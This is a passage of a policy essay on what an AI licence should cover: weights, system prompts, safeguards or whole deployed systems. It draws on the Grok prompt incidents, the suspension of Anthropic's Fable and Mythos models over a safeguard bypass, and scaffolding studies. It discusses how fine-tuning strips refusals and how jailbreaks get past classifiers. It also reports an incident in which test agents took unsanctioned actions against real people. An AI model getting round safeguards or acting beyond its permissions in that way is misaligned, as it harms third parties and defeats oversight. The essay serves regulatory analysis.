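| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

All of these models are far smaller than the ones a licensing law would target, and larger models may tolerate compression better. Still, the results support treating each compressed copy as a separate artifact, giving it its own fingerprint and rerunning the safety tests on it. A regulator could reasonably require less for 8-bit copies, since changes at 8 bits were small in all three studies. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies gave a different verdict on 3% to 10% of requests, although the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. An inspector should therefore compare rates over many requests rather than single answers.

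### Further training

Fine-tuning can do more damage than compression. Businesses use it for ordinary purposes, such as teaching a model their products or house style, but it can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which 100 harmless training examples were enough to degrade safety severely. A filter for harmful training data would not catch such examples.

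*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation for why harmless fine-tuning can make models less safe. The fine-tuned models could still recognize dangerous requests but had become more willing to comply with requests in general. The size of the effect is hard to predict. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested small models from three families after harmless training in different languages and found that the effects varied, though less among the larger models. One Llama model became more compliant with harmful requests and less compliant with ordinary ones.

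Dangerous abilities are much harder to remove than refusals. Developers usually train refusals late, on top of knowledge the model already has, and O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities. If a regulator tested the weights as delivered and approved them because the model refused every dangerous request, it would be certifying the behavior that is easiest to remove. The developer of a closed model can at least control who fine-tunes it, but a certificate for an open-weight model would cover the original file and give almost no assurance about the versions people made from it.

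### Protection that survives tampering

The obvious remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. One filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms. An AI classifier could then review those documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest filtering removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required.

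The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning. On questions related to biological threats they did much worse, and in one of the two test formats they scored no better than chance. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. According to the paper, earlier protections, added after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of such training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the rival protection the team tested.

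This is the best evidence that weights can carry a safeguard worth certifying, but the filtered models could still answer the questions when the researchers gave them the relevant text, as a search tool would. Adding a second protection to the weights helped, but none of the defenses withstood supplied text and further training together. The researchers note that a search tool adds limited danger, because a person could read the same documents without the model.

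The study also tested knowledge with exam-style questions, which don't directly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Filtering may be less useful against hacking, because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and fixing them, and few developers would remove the material that teaches this skill from a coding model's training data.

### The worst-case rule

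A regulator could accept that safeguards are fragile and refuse to give them any credit. Its testers would remove the refusals, switch off the classifiers and do whatever else they could to bring out dangerous abilities. The regulator would approve the weights only if the result was still acceptable. If *W* is the weights and *M* is the set of changes an attacker could afford to make, the rule is:

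approve *W* only if the highest risk of *m*(*W*), over every change *m* in *M*, is below the limit

If the set *M* is complete, this is a strong guarantee. It holds even if the classifiers fail, someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them. It also covers compressed and fine-tuned copies, since an attacker could make those changes. For the risks it had tested, the regulator would not need to inspect system prompts or monitor safeguards.

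Testers can try only some of the possible changes. Each attempt gives only a lower bound on the risk, and failed attempts don't prove that a cleverer one would also fail. The certificate would therefore have to state how hard the testers tried. The longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a government that had stolen a model could use vastly more computing time. Better scaffolding may also appear after the test, so the guarantee would weaken over time.

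Salvador proposed a milder rule, under which the developer's tests should try to draw out the model's worst behavior using only methods available in the planned deployment. The tests should include fine-tuning if the developer intends to publish the weights or sell a fine-tuning service, but can omit it if users can only send requests to a closed model. This is fairer to closed products, but it makes approval depend on the developer keeping the weights secure, so Salvador's deployment card can add security requirements.

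The full worst-case rule would forbid many useful products. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix them could also find them for an attacker, and a model that helps vaccine researchers may contain information that a weapon maker wants. Today a developer can offer such a model with classifiers, verified customers and monitoring. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues recommended deployment with appropriate safeguards for many models that were too risky to release without restrictions. A worst-case rule removes that option because it treats a well-guarded model the same as one that anybody can download. OpenAI added extra classifiers for the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, which suggests that the company did not consider refusals alone sufficient, so both models might have failed under such a rule.

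A ban would also delay attackers less than it once did. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. By December 2026 the best of them was about three months behind, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. If one country kept a product with safeguards off the market, its hospitals could lose a useful defense while attackers waited a few months for a foreign model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

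The rule also wouldn't work for everyday harms. Almost any language model will produce stereotyped answers if someone trains it to, so a worst-case test for bias would reject nearly every model. The rule makes sense only for severe harms that depend on rare abilities, which a model can lack altogether, so a company could pass it and still sell a hiring assistant that discriminated.

Filtering could help some products pass a worst-case test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of a closed model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. The vaccine researchers would get their answers, but someone who stole the weights would not get the database. The weights might then pass, but the approval would not cover the decision about who may open the database.

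The worst-case rule suits open-weight releases best, because people will remove the safeguards. For closed models, it could shorten the review. If the weights pass, the regulator does not need to examine the safeguards against those severe harms. If the weights fail, the regulator has to refuse the product or include the safeguards in the approval.

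## Should the approval include the system prompt and safeguards?

An approval of the weights alone would not cover changes to the system prompt and classifiers, which can greatly change how a product behaves. Twice in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive material on X after a change to its instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products with different classifiers, and the US government cleared them on different terms.

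### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Early on May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service or how much a baseball player earned. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported xAI's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. In February, according to an xAI co-founder, an employee had made another unapproved change, and Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

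After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers, according to IT-Online.

A worse failure followed in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a post reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to software "upstream" of the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives more of xAI's explanation. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and fed the model outdated instructions for 16 hours. Through experiments, xAI traced the behavior to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct",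 another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to echo extremist views already in a thread.

A license that covered only Grok's weights would have remained valid through both incidents. If it had also covered the prompt, the May change would have violated it. The July case is harder because other software had inserted the lines. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. A regulator that approved the published file would have approved something different from what the model received. The approval would therefore need to cover all the standing instructions that reach the model, whichever program adds them.

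These explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model. Musk, however, spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt and then complained of too much "garbage" at the "foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Days later, though, xAI changed the prompt to address two other faults. One was that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject, according to a company notice that Willison (2025) quoted. The same three lines might have done little harm in a different model, so a regulator would have to test the prompt and the weights together.

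### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, describes them as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software.

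Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, answered it instead, and Fable informed the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, and that in all the others Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

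For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned a third configuration for a small number of biology researchers.

| Configuration | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | The public |
| Mythos 5 | Off | On | Glasswing partners |
| Planned biology version | On | Off | Selected life science researchers |

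Anthropic's announcement calls the biology version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another. If a certificate listed only those two names, it would be unclear whether it covered the biology version.

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Fable 5 has the same weights, but it made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks when its classifiers were blocking requests, although nobody tried to evade them in those tests. A regulator that tested only Fable would have learned almost nothing about what Mythos could do for an attacker.

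The arrangement also brings a second set of weights into the product. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, people who asked about hacking would get better answers, even though Fable's weights and classifiers had not changed. An approval that covers the safeguards therefore has to name the fallback model.

Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to try to break the safeguards. It was mainly worried about a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior rather than one answer. A bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, turned up no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress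 toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first session. Anthropic wrote that completely preventing such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

### The order of June 12

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who told Reuters that government officials had helped test Fable 5 before its public release and had approved its deployment. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

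On June 12, ten days after the president's executive order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either product. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both products for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

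The license requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lawyers could not agree on what these product names covered. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that this would be the first time the Commerce Department had controlled a model itself, rather than its weights or source code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) identified three possible targets: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Members of Congress who wrote to the department on June 18 thought the action concerned "a single AI model"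 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that companies check model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings for anything that still led to either product.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, pointed to the bypass. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns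 about Chinese access* that the order was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks. An official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, testified that the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

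Each of these reasons would lead to a different kind of approval. If the problem was the bypass, Fable's safeguards had failed and a better classifier could fix them. If a China-linked group was using Mythos, Anthropic's control over access had failed, and no classifier on Fable would have helped. "Mythos level" describes an ability in the weights, which neither a better classifier nor tighter access control would change.

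Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and argued that the same standard, applied to every developer, would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In one case Fable had also produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

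Many outside experts sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it, although Anthropic had shared the report with her. CEPA, a think tank, objected that the government had cleared a model before launch, then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a licensing regime might be necessary, but called this one arbitrary, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* made the point most relevant to certification, that every model will have flaws that need patching. If each flaw is grounds for a shutdown, no approval that includes safeguards can last.

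### What the government approved

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign staff and to the organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place but kept the right to change the list at any time. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

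The government therefore cleared the product with fewer classifiers first. Both products have the same weights, so the weights cannot explain this order. But Mythos went to organizations the government had approved by name, while Fable was open to anyone with an account. Since Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity classifiers for Mythos, the "appropriate safeguards" for that product must have consisted largely of control over who could use it.

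Lutnick withdrew the controls on both products on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's account of the fix doesn't mention any change to the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick based the decision on the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

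In effect, the government approved the same weights file twice, once with a list of customers and once with a better classifier. But published accounts of the second approval's terms mention neither a version of the classifier nor a minimum success rate. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

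Anthropic therefore has to guess how far it may relax the classifier. It has good reason to do so, because the new version flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and the company announced that it would keep refining the classifier. According to Anthropic, the successor model, Fable 5.1, already allows some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked. With a proper certificate, both sides would have known whether that was permitted.

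### Judging a model "as deployed"

Days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It compared frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. It used the FAA as a template for AI regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release, subject to protections against political favoritism.

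The essay does not define what counts as the model. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month is more specific. Under one of its options, an agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that the models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency would then judge Fable and Mythos separately, since the same weights can be acceptable with a classifier and unacceptable without one.

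The test has the same form as the worst-case rule for bare weights. With *W* again as the weights, *S* as the safeguards and *A* as the set of attacks that someone could carry out by using the product, it becomes:

approve *W* with *S* only if the highest risk from *W* behind *S*, over every attack *a* in *A*, is below the limit

More products can pass if the approval includes the system prompt and safeguards, because users can rephrase a request repeatedly but cannot retrain the model or delete the classifier. However, the approval is then valid only while the safeguards are running and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

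The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could fine them, bar them from deploying further models until they corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency, which might have to go to court and might have no power to act on its own view of the risk. Under that last limit, the agency could not have acted in June on Amazon's report alone. Anthropic's own assessment or an independent evaluator would first have had to find a significant risk.

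The FAA comparison suits the "as deployed" test quite well, since the passenger limit on a 747's upper deck also depends on the aircraft's escape slides. But unlike escape slides, which only have to cope with wind and fire, classifiers face attackers who study them for weaknesses, so a test from the day of approval becomes less informative as the attackers learn.

This approach also suits Anthropic's business, which is selling access to closed models behind classifiers that it runs. A company that publishes its weights could claim little credit for its safeguards. Lawmakers should be aware of Anthropic's interest, but the distinction is fair because downloaded copies lack those safeguards.

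### Minimum performance for safeguards

Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that people will probably find universal ones eventually. Reddie (2026) warned in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that rules assuming perfect technical control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

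A regulator can deal with this by setting a performance floor, a minimum result that the safeguards must achieve in specified tests and maintain after approval. The certificate would list the required results instead of the classifier's exact file. For hacking, it could specify what share of harmful requests the product must block, how long the product must withstand skilled testers looking for a universal jailbreak, and how quickly the developer must fix a serious jailbreak.

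The share of blocked requests can look more reassuring than it is. If a product blocks a fraction *p* of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − *p*^*n*

At a block rate of 99%, someone who tries 10 times has about a 10% chance of success, and someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. Even at 99.9%, 100 attempts succeed about 10% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. A minimum block rate for single requests therefore has to come with monitoring that detects and stops repeated attempts. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. If the approval relies on that monitoring, the certificate should require it.

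Regulators can check such a floor with ordinary statistics. If a classifier blocks all of about 300 randomly chosen harmful requests, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests of that kind. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, they need about 3,000. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. Anthropic's figure of over 99% was for one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. Regulators would need to keep some tests secret and regularly add new attacks.

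The number of hours spent testing is also hard to interpret. Over 1,000 hours of bug bounty work produced no universal jailbreak of Fable, yet the UK institute made progress toward one almost immediately. The certificate would have to specify the testers' skill and access as well as how long they spent.

The regulator also has to decide which bypasses matter. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use such a scale to suspend an approval only after a severe bypass and to set a repair deadline for milder ones. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is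 right that weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic proposed the scale just after defending itself against the report of that bypass, and a developer shouldn't grade its own failures. The government's testing office or an independent evaluator would be a better judge.

### Security for the weights

Theft of the weights remains a serious weakness of the "as deployed" test. For example, someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, without needing to be on an access list.

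Anthropic and Amodei both say security should be a legal requirement. Under the framework, developers would have to protect their weights, their training and serving computers, and their partners' access against outsiders and their own staff. They would regularly hire people to attack these defenses, and would tell the agency what kinds of problems they found and whether they had fixed them. Independent evaluators, and anyone else with access to a version with weaker safeguards, would also have to meet security standards.

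The framework scales these duties to the consequences of a theft, so a regulator has good reason to test the bare weights even if it plans to approve the guarded product. If the bare weights are dangerous, the regulator can still approve the product but demand stronger security, whereas a worst-case rule would require it to refuse. Stronger security makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one happens, so a regulator might still reasonably refuse to approve models with the most extreme abilities.

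People could also get around the safeguards without theft. An outsider might use a trusted partner's account to reach Mythos. A competitor could use distillation to copy some of Fable's skills into a model that lacks Fable's classifiers, so Anthropic built a classifier to detect distillation. An approval that relies on safeguards should therefore cover account checks and protection against distillation as well as the filters for dangerous topics.

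The security needed may also fall over time, and the regulator could then relax the requirement. A thief gains less by stealing a model once many others have the same ability. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cited tests in which the UK institute ran models through a simulated multi-step cyberattack. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, completed it in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two.

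### Room to change a classifier or a prompt

Developers update safeguards more often than a licensing office could review them. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier AI models. Within two days, Anthropic replaced it with one that sends such requests to an Opus model. The new cybersecurity classifier followed less than three weeks later. If the company had needed approval for each change, attackers could have kept using a known bypass while officials reviewed the fix.

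The way Anthropic sets its classifiers suggests a solution. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of probably harmless ones that the company calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak only gets requests within this margin through, the attacker still has not reached the dangerous behavior. Anthropic gave Fable a wider margin than any of its earlier models and believes that the reported jailbreaks, including Amazon's, got no further than the margin.

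A regulator could approve a minimum level of performance for the safeguards and let the developer change them freely as long as they meet it. Suppose the certificate requires a product to block 99.9% of clearly harmful test requests and 90% of ambiguous ones, and the classifier at launch blocks 99.95% and 98%. The developer could release an update that blocks 99.92% and 93% without further approval. An update that blocked only 85% of the ambiguous requests would need approval, even if it still blocked 99.95% of the harmful ones. The developer could tighten the classifier at any time, and so could fix a new bypass the same day.

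Tightening safeguards can also block defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. CyberScoop reported complaints from some cybersecurity professionals that Fable blocked routine defensive work even before the new classifier. The risk of losing customers normally limits how much a developer blocks, but a developer that fears another sudden order has a strong reason to block too much anyway. A published minimum for safeguards would let it stop tightening at a level the regulator had already accepted.

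Margins do not work for a system prompt because there is no useful measure of how far one prompt is from another, whereas a regulator can measure how many requests a classifier blocks. Grok's failure in July involved three short lines. If the developer writes the prompt, as xAI does for Grok on X, the regulator could approve the exact text and a set of tests that the developer must rerun after every edit, which is manageable for one chatbot with one prompt.

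Including the system prompt in the approval would be impractical for a model that thousands of businesses use, each with its own prompt. The regulator should instead require the safeguards to meet their minimum standards whatever the prompt, and should test them with prompts written to weaken them. Separate classifiers such as Fable's are well suited to this requirement because they check the exchange from outside the model. Refusals that the model learned in training are more easily weakened by the prompt, since the model reads the operator's instructions along with the user's request.

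An approval meant to prevent catastrophic misuse should therefore always include the safeguards, but it needs to include the system prompt only if the developer relies on it to prevent that misuse. This rule would not cover an incident like Grok's, in which the prompt caused hateful speech. A regulator that also wanted to prevent such incidents would have to approve the prompt too.

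## Should the approval cover the whole deployed system?

An approval of the weights and safeguards leaves out the tools, scaffolding and data around them. With those parts, the payroll assistant may be able to make a bank transfer that it could otherwise only describe. Some researchers conclude that safety can be judged only for a complete system in a particular setting. But a single model can run in far more combinations of parts and settings than anyone could test.

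### Safety as a property of the system

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates this view with phishing emails. A phishing email may read like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model can't access, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, to be outside the model.

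Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions for output that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children.

There may be no way to certify a model's weights against misuse. But approving the whole deployed system would not prevent phishing either. A regulator could list every part of an email assistant in the approval, and the assistant would still write a phishing email, because the harmful content is on a linked web page outside the system. The approval would also have to specify who may use the system and for what.

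Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. The data-filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this, since a model that never learned about biological threats lacks that knowledge in every product built on it, unless someone supplies the information.

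A later essay, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, takes the system view further. Its example is an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", which is harmless however intelligent its model is. That is correct, but few valuable products have outputs this restricted. A coding assistant can write almost any program, so a regulator has to know what that program can access when it runs.

### What each part adds

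Scaffolding, which researchers often call a "harness", gives a model several things it lacks on its own, the most basic of which is feedback. A model that can run its own code sees the error message and can try again. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined how agents recovered from failures. They found that the models started almost all repairs themselves, but success often depended on whether the scaffold returned the error in a form the model could use. One scaffold set no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung with no signal to the model that anything was wrong.

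*Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment that measured the parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory, which lets a model keep notes during a long task, added 5.6 percentage points to the success rate. Tools added 3.3 points, while changing the system prompt alone reduced the rate by 2.3.

Adding components to a system does not always improve its results. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to a simple coding scaffold. The most reliable gains came from better file tools and from specialized helpers, which are extra runs of the model with a narrow job such as testing. Compressing the history of a long task sometimes made results worse. All the components together added about seven points for one model and six for another.

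Permissions may hardly change a model's test score, but they greatly change the possible harm because they determine what its actions can affect. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that, during a routine test of hacking abilities in July 2026, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organizations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. On a sealed network, agents running on the same weights could not have reached those people and organizations.

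The last addition is computation at run time, which evaluators usually measure in tokens. A larger budget lets an agent work longer or make more attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect on hacking tasks by estimating the length of the longest task a model could complete with 80% reliability, in hours of a human expert's time. For the newest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

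Ordinary criminals can afford large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost around $10 on average. A regulator that tested with a small budget could therefore misjudge whether a model crosses a risk threshold.

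Extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers measure how much scaffolding matters by holding the model and tasks fixed and changing only the software around the model. In one of the largest such efforts, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, including Narayanan, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of AI agents. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. A specialized scaffold beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark that involves reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on one that involves fixing real software bugs. Telling the model to reason for longer, by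 contrast, failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed data from the leaderboard and found that, at a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model did. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But the data include few general-purpose scaffolds, and some of the specialized ones may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

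*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a smaller, preregistered experiment in which five models answered questions that required web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% of the time in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if they count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, so not all of the gap came from how the scaffold organized the work.

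METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found almost no difference in a similar comparison. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's basic scaffolds with the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the basic scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. The products may have shown no clear advantage partly because companies design them for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

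Most of this work measures ability, but licensing also depends on how a model behaves. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. A third, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop was an effect of the test format, because splitting multiple-choice questions removed their answer options.

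The averages also hid large differences. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concluded that each configuration needs its own test. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules. One small Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. The scaffold made no significant difference for one of the other models.

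### Whether the newest models still need scaffolding

Some evidence suggests that better models need less scaffolding. If so, regulators could eventually ignore it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared the best available scaffolds with a basic one on software tasks. The best scaffolds' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then appeared to shrink, although the benchmark may have become too easy. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a November test of organizing scattered information, scaffolds moved the average score by less than a point in either direction, while the best and worst models were 27 points apart.

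Anthropic has reported evidence on both sides. Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal scaffold that supplied only screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. But in another game, Slay the Spire, letting the models keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

Other results from 2026 suggest that scaffolding still matters a great deal on hard tasks. Li and colleagues gave newer models 63 difficult command-line tasks in several scaffolds, including two called OpenHands and PI:

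| Model | Solved in OpenHands | Solved in PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 of 63 | 19 of 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 63 | 38 of 63 |

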